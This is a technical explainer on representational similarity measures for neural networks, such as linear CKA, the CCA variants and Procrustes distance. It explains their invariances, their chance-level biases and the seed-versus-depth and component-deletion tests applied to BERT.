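# Sensitivity and specificity tests for representational similarity measures

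## The measures and what the two tests ask

A neural network passes an input, such as an image or a sentence, through a series of layers, and the neurons in each layer produce a list of numbers called activations. A representational similarity measure compares two networks' activations on the same inputs and gives the result as a single number. Researchers use these measures to judge whether networks that started from different random weights end up similar, whether wide networks learn what narrow ones learn, and how closely an artificial network matches recordings from a brain.

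A similarity of 0.95 between two networks, on a scale from 0 to 1, means little until we know what unrelated networks would score and which differences would have lowered the score. Chance alone can produce a score that high. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) approximates the value of linear CKA, the most popular measure, for two matrices of independent random numbers. With 4,096 neurons in each network and 215 inputs, the approximation is 0.95. Real activations are less spread out than pure noise, so their chance level is usually lower. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that the chance level grows with a layer's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions over which the activations spread.

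Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) address this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They call a similarity score "uninterpretable without a baseline" and build the baseline by repeatedly shuffling one network's inputs so that they no longer match the other's, and recomputing the score each time. Murphy and colleagues recommend a debiased version of CKA, which stays near zero on random and shuffled data. But a score above chance shows only that two networks are related, as networks trained on the same task usually are.

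It is harder to find out which differences affect a score. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) adjusted random noise until its similarity to recordings from monkey brains came close to the maximum. Along the way, they trained classifiers to decode the monkeys' task from the synthetic data. On one dataset, the score at which the classifier recovered about 90 per cent of the task information ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure, so no single value counts as a good score. On another, CKA came close to 1 while the classifier still decoded less from the synthetic data than from the real neurons.

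*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) proposed evaluating the measures the way a statistician evaluates a diagnostic test. A measure should respond to changes that affect what the network can do (sensitivity) and should not respond to irrelevant changes (specificity).

### Representations, principal components, probes and seeds

For a layer with $p$ neurons and a set of $n$ inputs, the representation is a matrix $A$ with $p$ rows and $n$ columns. Row $j$ lists the activations of neuron $j$ on all the inputs, and column $i$ lists the activations of all the neurons on input $i$. All the formulas below use this layout, as do Ding and colleagues. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019), which proposed CKA for comparing neural networks, puts the inputs in rows, so a reader has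 to transpose its formulas to match the ones here.

Both representations, $A$ and $B$, are centred and then normalised before they are compared. Centring subtracts from each row its own mean, so that every neuron averages zero over the inputs. (Ding and colleagues write "column" here, which fits a matrix whose columns are neurons.) Normalisation divides the whole matrix by its Frobenius norm, written $\|A\|_F$ for $A$, which is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The squared entries of each matrix then add up to 1. $A$ and $B$ may have different numbers of neurons, but their columns must stand for the same inputs in the same order. Let $A$ have $p_1$ neurons and $B$ have $p_2$, with $p_1 \le p_2$.

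A representation with only two neurons can be drawn as a scatter plot. Each input is a dot whose horizontal position is the activation of neuron 1 and whose vertical position is the activation of neuron 2. If the neurons tend to rise and fall together, the dots form a narrow ellipse along the diagonal. The long axis of the ellipse is the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. The short axis, at right angles to it, is the second. The long axis might account for 96 per cent of the variance and the short axis for 4 per cent. A layer of 768 neurons has up to 768 such axes, most of them short.

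The singular value decomposition finds the axes for a matrix of any size:

$$A = U \Sigma V^\top .$$

The columns of $U$ are the principal components. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, and for a normalised representation $\sigma_i^2$ is the share of the variance along component $i$. Each row of $V^\top$ gives the inputs' positions along one component, with the row rescaled to unit length. Deleting a component discards every input's coordinate along it, which in the drawing flattens the cigar onto the diagonal.

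A short axis can still matter. Suppose the inputs are photographs, the long axis follows their brightness, and all the dogs lie slightly above the diagonal and all the cats slightly below it. Only the 4 per cent axis then distinguishes cats from dogs. A linear probe, a simple classifier that a researcher trains on the columns of $A$ without changing the network, can detect this distinction. It learns a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ so that the sign of $w^\top a + b$ predicts the label of an input with activations $a$. Its accuracy on unseen inputs indicates how much about the label a linear classifier can recover from the layer. Kornblith and colleagues and Cloos and colleagues both fitted their probes with logistic regression, the standard method. On the sheet of paper the probe is a line, and a line along the diagonal separates the animals perfectly. Deleting the second component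 reduces the probe's accuracy to chance.

A seed is the number that initializes a random number generator. In training, it determines the initial weights, the order of the examples, or both. Two networks with the same architecture and training data but different seeds end up with different weights, and neuron 17 in one has no particular relation to neuron 17 in the other. But they tend to make much the same predictions on data like the training data, so a change of seed is the obvious first candidate for a difference that a similarity measure should ignore.

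### Five distances

Ding and colleagues compared five measures, which are easiest to write as distances, with 0 for representations that are identical under the measure. For CKA and the CCA family, the distance is 1 minus the similarity, so the similarity of 0.95 above is a distance of 0.05.

Linear CKA, short for centred kernel alignment with a linear kernel, is

$$d_{\mathrm{CKA}}(A,B) = 1 - \frac{\|AB^\top\|_F^2}{\|AA^\top\|_F \,\|BB^\top\|_F}.$$

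A kernel is a rule for scoring how alike two inputs are, and the linear kernel is the dot product of their activations. The numerator can be computed in two ways, which Kornblith and colleagues show to be equal. One is to add up the squared dot products between every neuron in $A$ and every neuron in $B$. The other is to multiply the corresponding entries of $A^\top A$ and $B^\top B$, which list the dot products of every pair of inputs in the first and second networks, and add up the results. The denominator scales this sum so that it cannot exceed 1. Linear CKA is therefore high when inputs that lie close together in one network also lie close together in the other, even if individual neurons don't correspond.

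Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for directions instead. It picks one weighted sum of the neurons in $A$ and one of the neurons in $B$ so that the two resulting lists of $n$ numbers correlate as strongly as possible:

$$\rho_1 = \max_{w,\,s} \frac{\langle w^\top A,\; s^\top B\rangle}{\|w^\top A\|\,\|s^\top B\|}.$$

It then repeats the search, with the condition that the new lists be uncorrelated with all the earlier ones from the same network, and so obtains $\rho_2$, $\rho_3$ and so on down to $\rho_{p_1}$. In practice nobody searches. One replaces each representation by a matrix of unit-length, mutually orthogonal rows that span the same space ($V^\top$ from the decomposition above will do, without any rows that belong to singular values of zero), multiplies the first matrix by the transpose of the second, and reads off the singular values of the product, which are the canonical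 correlations. Two summaries are in common use:

$$d_{\bar\rho}(A,B) = 1 - \frac{1}{p_1}\sum_i \rho_i, \qquad d_{R^2}(A,B) = 1 - \frac{1}{p_1}\sum_i \rho_i^2 .$$

The mean CCA distance is one minus the average canonical correlation. Mean squared CCA averages the squared correlations instead, so intermediate correlations add more to the distance. For example, with $\rho_1 = 1$ and $\rho_2 = 0.5$, the mean CCA distance is 0.25 and the mean squared CCA distance is 0.375. Both measures weight every pair of canonical directions equally, however little of the variance in the activations the pair accounts for.

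Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, objected to the equal vote, since a network may not need many of those directions. Their projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) is a weighted average:

$$d_{\mathrm{PWCCA}}(A,B) = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, a_j\rangle| .$$

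Here $h_i$ is the list $w_i^\top A$ for the $i$-th canonical correlation, rescaled to length 1, and $a_j$ is row $j$ of $A$, the activations of neuron $j$. The weight $\alpha_i$ is large when many neurons overlap strongly with $h_i$. The weights come from $A$ alone, so swapping $A$ and $B$ can change the result, which is why Morcos and colleagues call the measure a pseudo-distance.

The Procrustes distance is the most literal of the five. Rotate or reflect one cloud of points until it lies as nearly as possible on top of the other, then add up the squared gaps that remain:

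$$d_{\mathrm{Proc}}(A,B) = \min_{R^\top R = I} \|B - RA\|_F^2 = \|A\|_F^2 + \|B\|_F^2 - 2\,\|AB^\top\|_* .$$

The nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. It appears in the formula because expanding the square leaves only one term that depends on the rotation, $-2\,\mathrm{tr}(RAB^\top)$. If $AB^\top$ has the singular value decomposition $USV^\top$, the best rotation is $R = VU^\top$, which makes the trace equal the sum of the singular values. (Ding and colleagues print $A^\top B$ in this formula, again the expression for inputs in rows.) The minimisation needs layers of equal width, but the right-hand side can also be computed when the widths differ. For normalised representations, the distance is $2 - 2\|AB^\top\|_*$ and lies between 0 and 2.

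CKA and Procrustes both start from the matrix $AB^\top$. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) explains that CKA sums the squares of its singular values, while Procrustes sums the singular values themselves. Minor directions therefore count much less in CKA than in Procrustes.

Conventions vary a good deal between papers, so Procrustes values from different papers can't be compared without checking the formulas. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines the Procrustes distance as the square root of the quantity above, while Cloos and colleagues turn it into an angle and rescale it so that 1 means identical. Cloos and colleagues also collected about 100 similarity measures from 14 software packages to make the naming more consistent.

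### What each distance ignores

A distance is invariant to a transformation if applying the transformation to either representation never changes the distance. Three transformations matter most here. A rotation or reflection turns or flips the cloud of points without altering its shape; reordering the neurons is a special case. Uniform scaling multiplies every activation by the same positive number. An invertible linear map, $A \mapsto MA$ with any invertible matrix $M$, can stretch some directions and squeeze others, which can make an elongated cloud round, but it can always be undone.

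| Distance | Range | Rotation or reflection | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0 to 1 | ignores | ignores | reacts |
| Mean CCA | 0 to 1 | ignores | ignores | ignores |
| Mean squared CCA | 0 to 1 | ignores | ignores | ignores |
| PWCCA | 0 to 1 | reacts | ignores | reacts |
| Procrustes | 0 to 2 | ignores | ignores, once normalised | reacts |

PWCCA is the exception in the table. Its canonical correlations do not change under rotation, but its weights can, because they sum absolute values over neurons and that sum depends on the choice of axes. Klabunde and colleagues list PWCCA as sensitive even to reordering the neurons, but this does not follow from the formula, since a sum is the same in any order. The formula also implies that an invertible linear map can change PWCCA only when applied to $A$, the representation that supplies the weights,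 and not when applied to $B$.

A small example illustrates the last column of the table. Let $A$ have two uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, and let $B$ be the same layer with the second neuron's activations tripled and the layer then normalised again. Both CCA distances between $A$ and $B$ are exactly 0. The PWCCA distance is also 0 here, because all the correlations equal 1 and so their weighted average is 1. The linear CKA distance is 0.22 and the Procrustes distance is 0.21.

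### Sensitivity and specificity

Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people for an infection that 100 of them have. The test is positive for 90 of the infected people, a sensitivity of 90 per cent, and negative for 855 of the 900 uninfected people, a specificity of 95 per cent. Ding and colleagues draw an analogy in which the patients are pairs of representations, the infection is a difference that matters for function, and a positive result is a large distance.

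Judging whether a distance is large requires a threshold, and one fixed number won't work for all five distances, since Procrustes has a different range. Ding and colleagues used the distance between networks that differ only in their random seed as the threshold. Rescaling a measure can't improve its results, because the threshold scales with the distances.

A useful measure needs both properties. A measure that returns 0 for every pair is perfectly specific because it never raises a false alarm, but it also never detects a difference. A measure that returns 1 for every pair, with any cut-off below 1, is perfectly sensitive but also flags differences that don't matter. Less extreme measures can also have one property without the other. Subtracting $B$ from $A$ neuron by neuron, without alignment, would detect the loss of the cat-and-dog axis, but it would also report a large difference between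 a layer and the same layer with its neurons reordered. Comparing only the first principal component might give steady results across seeds while missing the loss of the cat-and-dog axis.

Sensitivity and specificity also presuppose a ground truth. In the clinic, a slower and more reliable laboratory method can establish who is infected. For representations, somebody has to decide which differences matter before testing a measure. Ding and colleagues chose differences in function, measured by the accuracy of a probe or the accuracy of the whole network on inputs from a different source than its training data.

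Network behavior is a better check on a measure's sensitivity than on its specificity. Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two networks behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification step alone explains the gap. But two networks can give the same answers using quite different representations, and networks that agree on easy inputs may disagree on unfamiliar ones. So if probe accuracy drops sharply and the distance barely changes, the measure has missed something. If the distance is large between two networks that perform equally well, the measure may be responding to noise, or it may have detected a real difference that the chosen task does not reveal.

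In the tripled-neuron example, the choice of standard determines which measure is right. A new probe trained on $B$, with no penalty on large weights, can divide the second neuron's weight by three and reach exactly the accuracy it had on $A$. By that standard, the 0.22 from linear CKA is a false alarm and the 0 from CCA is correct. Kornblith and colleagues would disagree. They count such a stretch as a real difference because the scale of a direction affects how a network learns from it.

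## Before 2021: invariance and layer matching as the standard of quality

Until 2021, researchers mostly justified a similarity measure by arguing that it was invariant to the right transformations, or by showing that it gave plausible results on networks they already knew well.

### CCA and the problem of noise

The argument for CCA is that the next layer of a network can undo any invertible linear transformation of its input. If a layer produces activations $a$, the next layer computes $\sigma(Wa + b)$, with a weight matrix $W$, offsets $b$ and a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$. Replacing $a$ by $Ma$, for any invertible $M$, and $W$ by $WM^{-1}$ does not change what the network computes, because $WM^{-1}Ma = Wa$. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) wanted a measure that ignores all such transformations, and in *SVCCA* they were the first to use CCA to compare deep networks.

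Since plain CCA weights all directions equally, faint ones that hold only noise, different for every seed, drag the average correlation down. SVCCA (singular vector CCA) removes them first. It keeps the top principal components of each layer, enough to account for 99 per cent of the variance, runs CCA on those and averages the correlations. (The formula in the appendix adds up singular values and not their squares, which is a milder cut.)

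Raghu and colleagues illustrate the need for the cut with a layer of 50 dimensions and two larger layers of 200. Both larger layers contain the small layer's 50 dimensions, but the remaining 150 are noise in one and useful in the other. CCA between the small layer and either large one finds 50 perfect correlations, so it can't distinguish the two cases. If the noise has low variance, the cut shrinks the noisy layer to 50 dimensions and leaves the useful one at 200. The difference then shows in the number of directions kept, but not in the score, which is an average over the smaller layer's 50 directions and is still 1 in both cases.

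Raghu and colleagues tested how much the directions that SVCCA finds matter for accuracy. They trained two convolutional networks (image classifiers that apply the same small filters all over a picture) from different seeds on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They then restricted a layer of 512 neurons to its top SVCCA directions, without retraining. With 25 directions, the network was nearly as accurate as with all 512 neurons. Matching that accuracy took far more neurons, whether they were chosen at random or for being the most active. So the directions that two seeds share contain most of the information the network uses. This is evidence about the directions but not about the SVCCA score, because nobody damaged a representation and checked whether the SVCCA distance rose as accuracy fell.

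To find the noise, Morcos and colleagues compared a layer at successive points in training with the same layer at the end of training. They did this in convolutional networks and in recurrent language models, which read a text word by word. Many canonical correlations kept changing long after performance had levelled off, so the corresponding directions seemed unnecessary for the task. Directions that settled early stayed stable for the rest of training. Morcos and colleagues introduced PWCCA's weights to reduce the influence of the unsettled directions.

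They tested the weighting on artificial data with 200 neurons and 2,000 inputs. Between 20 and 199 of the neurons carried a signal, and the rest carried weaker noise. The second layer contained the same signal, rotated, and fresh noise. With 20 signal neurons, only 20 of the 200 correlations reflect the shared signal, so the plain mean is low even though the layers differ only in their noise. PWCCA stayed largely steady as the share of signal fell, and SVCCA did better than the plain mean but worse than PWCCA.

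The noise in this test was weak by design, so a measure that favours large directions was bound to do well. If the shared signal had been in the weak directions, like the axis that separated cats from dogs in the earlier example, the same weighting would have hidden it. Morcos and colleagues justify the design on the grounds that networks usually still work after their smallest weights are removed. This is a reasonable assumption about typical networks, but the test did not verify it.

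They also found a correlation of −0.96 between test accuracy and PWCCA distance across networks of different widths, so the more accurate networks were also more alike. This is not a clear test of whether PWCCA distance tracks function, because accuracy and similarity both rose with width, and any measure that shrinks with width would also have correlated strongly with accuracy.

### When width reaches the number of inputs

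Kornblith and colleagues objected to invariance to invertible linear maps. They proved that a measure with this invariance cannot distinguish two representations $A$ and $B$ with $p$ neurons and $n$ inputs when $p \ge n$ and both have rank $n$, meaning that no input's activations are a weighted sum of the other inputs' activations.

1. Add $p - n$ columns $K_A$ to $A$ so that $[A\;K_A]$ is a square, invertible matrix. Do the same for $B$ with columns $K_B$.
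2. Let $M = [B\;K_B]\,[A\;K_A]^{-1}$. This matrix is invertible, and $MA = B$.
3. For any third representation $C$, the invariance gives $s(A,C) = s(MA,C) = s(B,C)$, where $s$ is the similarity score.

If $C = B$, then $s(A,B) = s(B,B)$, so two wide layers with nothing in common get the same score as a layer compared with itself. With centring, the same argument already applies at $p = n - 1$, because each column must sum to zero and the rank is therefore at most $n - 1$.

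Three photographs and two neurons are enough to see this. Let the columns stand for a first cat, a second cat and a dog:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&2&-4\\1&-1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}2&-4&2\\1&0&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M=\begin{pmatrix}-0.5&3\\0.25&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

In $A$ the two cats lie close together and the dog lies far away. In $B$ the second cat and the dog have swapped places. Because $MA = B$, both CCA distances and the PWCCA distance are 0. The linear CKA distance is 0.63 and the Procrustes distance is 0.64. With three inputs and two neurons, each network's representation is a triangle in the plane. Stretching and shearing can turn any triangle into any other, so CCA cannot distinguish any two such networks.

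The failure is gradual. For independent random activations, the expected mean squared CCA similarity is $p_2/(n-1)$, where $p_2$ is the width of the wider layer and $n$ is the number of inputs. This is because a random direction in $n-1$ dimensions has, on average, that fraction of its squared length in a given $p_2$-dimensional subspace. With 500 neurons in the wider layer and 1,000 inputs, the expected similarity between unrelated layers is about 0.5.

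Convolutional layers easily reach this range. To compare different layers, Raghu and colleagues counted each filter at each position in the image as a separate neuron. A layer with 16 filters and 32 by 32 positions has 16,384 neurons, more than the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10.

More inputs would fix this problem, but Kornblith and colleagues also objected that scale affects learning, which is true for any sample size. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, learns fastest along directions with high variance. Rotating the activations doesn't affect learning speed if the initial weights have no preferred direction. They also found that networks from different seeds develop similar large principal components, so the distances between inputs are similar too. They concluded that a measure should ignore rotations and uniform scaling but change under other linear maps. This is a good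 argument about training and about what networks from different seeds have in common, but it doesn't establish that a trained network relies only on its large components.

### The layer-matching check

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a "sanity check" for comparing the measures. If two networks of the same architecture are trained from different seeds, each layer in one should be most similar to the layer at the same depth in the other. They ran the check on ten small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, and on the encoders of ten Transformers (the architecture behind most current language models) trained to translate English into German. Each encoder had 12 sublayers, and they took the activations at four points in each sublayer. The table gives the percentage of layers that each measure matched correctly.

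| Measure | Convolutional network | Transformer, after normalisation | After rescaling | After attention or feed-forward step | After adding back the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.4 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 94.9 | 90.9 |
| Mean squared CCA | 10.6 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| SVCCA (mean) | 9.9 | 78.2 | 83.0 | 89.5 | 75.9 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |

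With about nine candidate layers, guessing would be right roughly 11 per cent of the time. On the convolutional networks, the CCA family did no better than that, and mean CCA did much worse. Changing the variance cut-off did not fix SVCCA's poor performance.

Every measure passed on the Transformers, and linear CKA ranked below both mean squared CCA and PWCCA at three of the four points. Unequal layer width is probably part of the explanation. The convolutional network's layers differ greatly in width, and the chance level of CCA rises with the width of the wider layer, so a layer's best match may simply be the widest layer available. The Transformer's sublayers all have the same width, and Kornblith and colleagues compared them on 75,804 tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than there were neurons.

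CKA nevertheless became the default, for several reasons. It was the only kind of measure to pass the layer-matching test on convolutional networks, which were then the standard object of study. It also matched layers across different architectures, where the others produced no recognisable pattern. It remains defined when a layer has more neurons than inputs, and linear CKA needs no matrix decomposition. In one case, its results also agreed with those of probes. Kornblith and colleagues made a convolutional network eight times deeper, which lowered its accuracy. By CKA, more than half of its layers were nearly the same as the last, and the accuracy of probes trained on each layer stopped improving less than halfway through the network. Murphy and colleagues describe the linear kernel as virtually ubiquitous in later work with CKA.

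The check is a weak test, though, because it uses only the order of the scores. A measure that gave the right layer 0.99 and all the others 0.98 would get full marks, even though nobody could use its values to decide whether two networks differ in a way that matters. Ding and colleagues later made the comparison between seed and depth more demanding.

The layer-matching test also assumes that corresponding layers of networks trained from different seeds are alike. A measure may fail the test because it is flawed or because the layers really differ. Raghu and colleagues, using SVCCA, had found the middle layers of two such networks to be less similar than the first and last ones. If a researcher picks CKA because it gives corresponding layers high similarity scores, those scores are no longer independent evidence that the layers are similar.

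Most importantly, the layer-matching check never removes information from a layer. Layers at different depths differ in many ways at once, so a measure can pick out the right one from coarse features. A score based only on each layer's singular values might pass, although it would ignore where each input lies. Passing the check is therefore weak evidence that a measure would detect the loss of the one direction a probe depends on. The check also did not include Procrustes distance, although Kornblith and colleagues derive it in an appendix.

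### Too few inputs, too few neurons

CKA avoids the collapse that the theorem describes, but a small sample distorts it too. The cause is the diagonal of the table of dot products, where each input meets itself. For random activations, the dot product of two different inputs is positive as often as negative, and in the numerator of CKA these entries largely cancel. An input's dot product with itself is always positive and grows with the number of neurons. The diagonals of both tables are therefore large and positive in the same places, and CKA counts this as agreement. The approximation that Murphy and colleagues use, which gave the 0.95 for random matrices at the start, can be written as

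$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{n+1}{p_1}\right)\left(1+\frac{n+1}{p_2}\right)}} .$$

For two layers of 1,000 neurons each, chance similarity is 0.50 with 1,000 inputs, 0.09 with 10,000 and 0.01 with 100,000.

The debiased version of CKA sets the diagonal to zero and adjusts the centring to match. If $K$ is the table of dot products with its diagonal removed, each entry off the diagonal becomes

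$$\tilde K_{ij} = K_{ij} - \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{l} K_{il} - \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{k} K_{kj} + \frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{k,l} K_{kl},$$

and the diagonal stays at zero. CKA is then computed from the two adjusted tables as before. The result can fall slightly below 0, so the distance can slightly exceed 1. Kornblith and colleagues had added this correction to an updated version of their work, but Murphy and colleagues still found the uncorrected form in later publications.

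They showed how much this matters by comparing two image classifiers with brain recordings from people who looked at the same pictures. With 720 pictures and brain scans of the primary visual cortex, ordinary CKA was only slightly higher when the responses were matched to the correct pictures than when they were shuffled. With magnetic recordings of brain activity, shuffling made no difference. This is a severe failure of sensitivity, because shuffling destroys every link between the two representations. Debiased CKA did separate the real scans from the shuffled ones, though its values were small. It also recovered a known pattern, in which early visual areas resemble early layers and later areas resemble later layers.

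Recording too few neurons biases the score in the opposite direction. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, studied the usual situation in neuroscience, where experimenters record a small sample of the neurons in a brain region and compare it with a complete artificial network. Dot products based on 20 neurons are noisy. The noise averages out in the numerator of CKA, but its square adds to the norm in the denominator, so the similarity comes out too low. Removing the diagonal does not help, because the noise also affects the other entries.

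When few neurons are recorded, the small principal components mix together and no longer resemble those of the full population, while the largest remain recognizable. This can change which of two models appears more similar to the brain. In a simulation with 200 stimuli, Kang and colleagues built one model that shared the brain's first three components and another that shared the next three. They gave the second model a higher true similarity to the brain, measured by CCA on the top ten components, but the first model scored higher when only 30 neurons were recorded.

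The correction assumes that the variances of the components follow a power law. It estimates the exponent from the recorded neurons, calculates how strongly each component must have blended with the others, and finds the original overlaps that best explain the observed ones. When two simulated populations were identical, it recovered a similarity close to 1 from about 20 neurons. On real recordings from the visual cortex, it raised the scores of the models tested, but the true values there are unknown, and the result depends on the power law being roughly right.

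Sampling neurons from an artificial network to save time or equalise widths introduces the same bias. When Morcos and colleagues compared networks of different widths, they used 128 random filters from each and noted that this would, if anything, make the wider networks look less alike than they were.

Network size can also create an apparent trend, because wider layers have a higher chance level. Gröger and colleagues show that this excess persists when the networks do share a signal. Depth adds to the excess when researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. With more pairs, the best score is likely to be higher by chance. Gröger and colleagues' upper limit on this excess grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs, so it is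 about a quarter higher for the 48-layer networks.

To fix this, they apply the shuffled baseline to the whole search, recording the best score after each shuffle. An observed best score counts only if it exceeds nearly all of the shuffled ones. They applied this test to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the 2024 claim that networks become more alike as they grow, even when some process images and others text. For CKA and similar measures, the trend largely disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours remained.

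Researchers have to deal with these biases before running a sensitivity or specificity test, because otherwise the result may reflect the sample size instead of the quality of the measure. If a layer has at least $n - 1$ neurons, CCA typically gives a distance of 0 for every pair, so it appears perfectly specific and completely insensitive regardless of its merits. For a layer of 768 neurons, the chance level of mean squared CCA is 0.77 with 1,000 inputs, 0.08 with 10,000 and 0.008 with 100,000.

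The bias may not cancel even when every comparison uses the same inputs. For example, deleting principal components lowers a layer's dimension, which alone can shift ordinary CKA. Debiased CKA removes most of this bias. For measures without a known correction, shuffled inputs at least give the chance level. If the distances change noticeably when recomputed on half of the inputs, the sample is too small.

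## The 2021 tests: changing the seed and deleting principal components

Ding and colleagues began with two simple tests, one for specificity and one for sensitivity. They ran both on BERT, a Transformer that Google released in 2018 and that learns by guessing words hidden from a text. The base version has 12 layers of 768 neurons. Another research group had already pretrained ten copies of it from different seeds (pretraining is the long first phase of training, on general text). Ding and colleagues recorded these copies' activations on sentences from MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for testing whether a system can tell if one sentence follows from the other.

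### Seed against depth

The specificity test compares the effect of changing the seed with the effect of moving to a different layer. To repeat it:

1. Take two networks with different pretraining seeds, run the same sentences through both, and centre and normalise the activations of every layer.
2. Compute the distance from each layer of the first network to all 12 layers of its own network and to all 12 layers of the other. That makes 288 distances per measure, 12 of them between a layer and itself.
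3. Do the same for four more pairs of networks and average the results.
4. Choose a layer and note its distance to the same layer in the other network. Then find how far apart two layers of one network must be before their distance exceeds this seed distance.

Ding and colleagues illustrate the result with layer 7. Under linear CKA, layer 7 of one network is closer to layer 7 of the other than to layers 4 and 10 of its own network, so a difference of three layers outweighs a change of seed. Under Procrustes, the difference has to be four or five layers. Under PWCCA, the two layer 7s are further apart than layer 7 is from any other layer of its own network, including the first and the last.

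PWCCA failed the seed test but passed the layer-matching check on Transformers because layer matching uses only distances between networks. If a change of seed adds the same amount to all of these distances, the matching doesn't change. Suppose each layer has distance 0.5 to its counterpart in another network and 0.6 to all the other layers there. The matching is then perfect, but the measure still fails the seed test if no two layers within a network are more than 0.4 apart.

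PWCCA does register depth. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *ReSi*, a benchmark of 24 measures, checked whether similarity falls steadily as two layers of one network lie further apart. For BERT fine-tuned on film reviews (trained further on that one task), the rank correlation between similarity and layer distance was 1.00 for PWCCA, 0.99 for Procrustes and 0.96 for CKA. Within a single BERT, then, PWCCA orders the layers perfectly. Its trouble begins when a second network comes in. (On an image classifier, ResNet18, the figures were 0.11, 0.55 and 0.87, so the good ordering does not carry over to every architecture.)

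PWCCA places two layers of one network closer together than two networks. This ordering is a misleading guide to function, because Ding and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy depends strongly on the layer's depth and only weakly on the seed. The ordering may still be right as a measure of shared directions. Each layer of a Transformer adds its output to its input, so much of what layer 5 holds passes straight on to layer 7, while a second network has no such connection to the first.

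### Deleting the smallest components

For the sensitivity test, Ding and colleagues damaged a layer step by step and recorded how much damage each measure let pass:

1. Decompose the layer as $A = U\Sigma V^\top$ and drop the $k$ columns of $U$ that belong to the smallest singular values. With the remaining columns $U_{-k}$, compute $\hat A_{-k} = U_{-k}^\top A$, which has $768 - k$ rows.
2. Train a linear probe on the reduced layer and measure its accuracy. The task was SST-2, in which a sentence from a film review is either positive or negative, so guessing gives 50 per cent.
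3. Compute the distance between $A$ and $\hat A_{-k}$.
4. Compute the average distance between networks with different seeds. This is the detection threshold.
5. Increase $k$ until the distance exceeds the threshold, and read off the probe's accuracy at that point.

The probe's accuracy on the last layer of BERT started at 80 per cent. The table lists the results alongside those of the seed test. The numbers of remaining components can be calculated from the percentages.

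| Measure | Layers of depth that outweigh a change of seed | Components deleted at the threshold | Components left, of 768 | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 3 | 97% | about 23 | 63% |
| Procrustes | 4 to 5 | about 85% | about 115 | 70% |
| PWCCA | more than the network has | about 55% | about 346 | 75% |

By the time CKA detects the deleted components, the probe has lost 17 of its original 30 percentage points of accuracy above chance. The loss is 10 points when Procrustes detects the deletion and 5 when PWCCA does. The seed test ranks the measures in the opposite order. Roughly, CKA gives most of its weight to the largest components, while the CCA family also counts small ones, which differ between seeds.

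In their introduction, Ding and colleagues put the result for CKA more strongly, writing that it fails to detect changes in all but the top 10 components. Keeping 10 components would mean deleting 98.7 per cent of them, but the reported 97 per cent for the last layer corresponds to keeping 23. The figure of 10 may refer to another layer, since they also plotted the test for the first layer of BERT but gave no figures for it in the text.

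Anyone who repeats the test has to choose, among other things, how to space the deletions. In a later benchmark, Ding and colleagues deleted 100 components at a time at first, then took smaller steps, ending with totals of 750, 758, 763 and 767. Steps of 100 throughout would be too coarse to locate a crossing at 97 per cent.

If the average runs only over the narrower representation, as in the convention $p_1 \le p_2$ above, the CCA distance is 0 however many components are deleted. Every direction that survives the deletion also exists in the full layer, so each of the $768 - k$ canonical correlations equals 1. The distance reflects the deletion only if the full layer serves as $A$, with a correlation of 0 for every deleted direction. In PWCCA, the full layer must also supply the weights.

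The choice of sentences matters too. Ding and colleagues computed their distances from activations on MNLI sentences but tested the probe on film reviews from SST-2, and they do not specify which sentences they used to find the components. A direction that varies little over MNLI sentences might vary a lot over film reviews, which are full of praise and complaint. It is safest to use the same sentences for the components, the distances and the probe.

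Another weakness of the test is that it penalises a measure for crossing the threshold late but never for crossing it early. A distance that rose above the threshold after the loss of one tiny component would score best, even if the probe worked as well as before. PWCCA's early crossing, at 55 per cent, is therefore only partly a merit. The probe has lost 5 points by then, and whether a loss of that size should count as a detectable difference is a matter of judgement.

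### Does the threshold produce CKA's failure?

The threshold in the second test is the same kind of quantity that the first test examines. If $d_{\text{seed}}$ is the average distance between seeds, a measure detects a deletion when

$$d(A, \hat A_{-k}) > d_{\text{seed}} .$$

A measure could therefore fail the sensitivity test because it responds weakly to deleting principal components, or because it responds so strongly to changing the seed that the effect of deletion is small by comparison. If CKA failed for the second reason, its failure would be weak evidence about how it treats small components.

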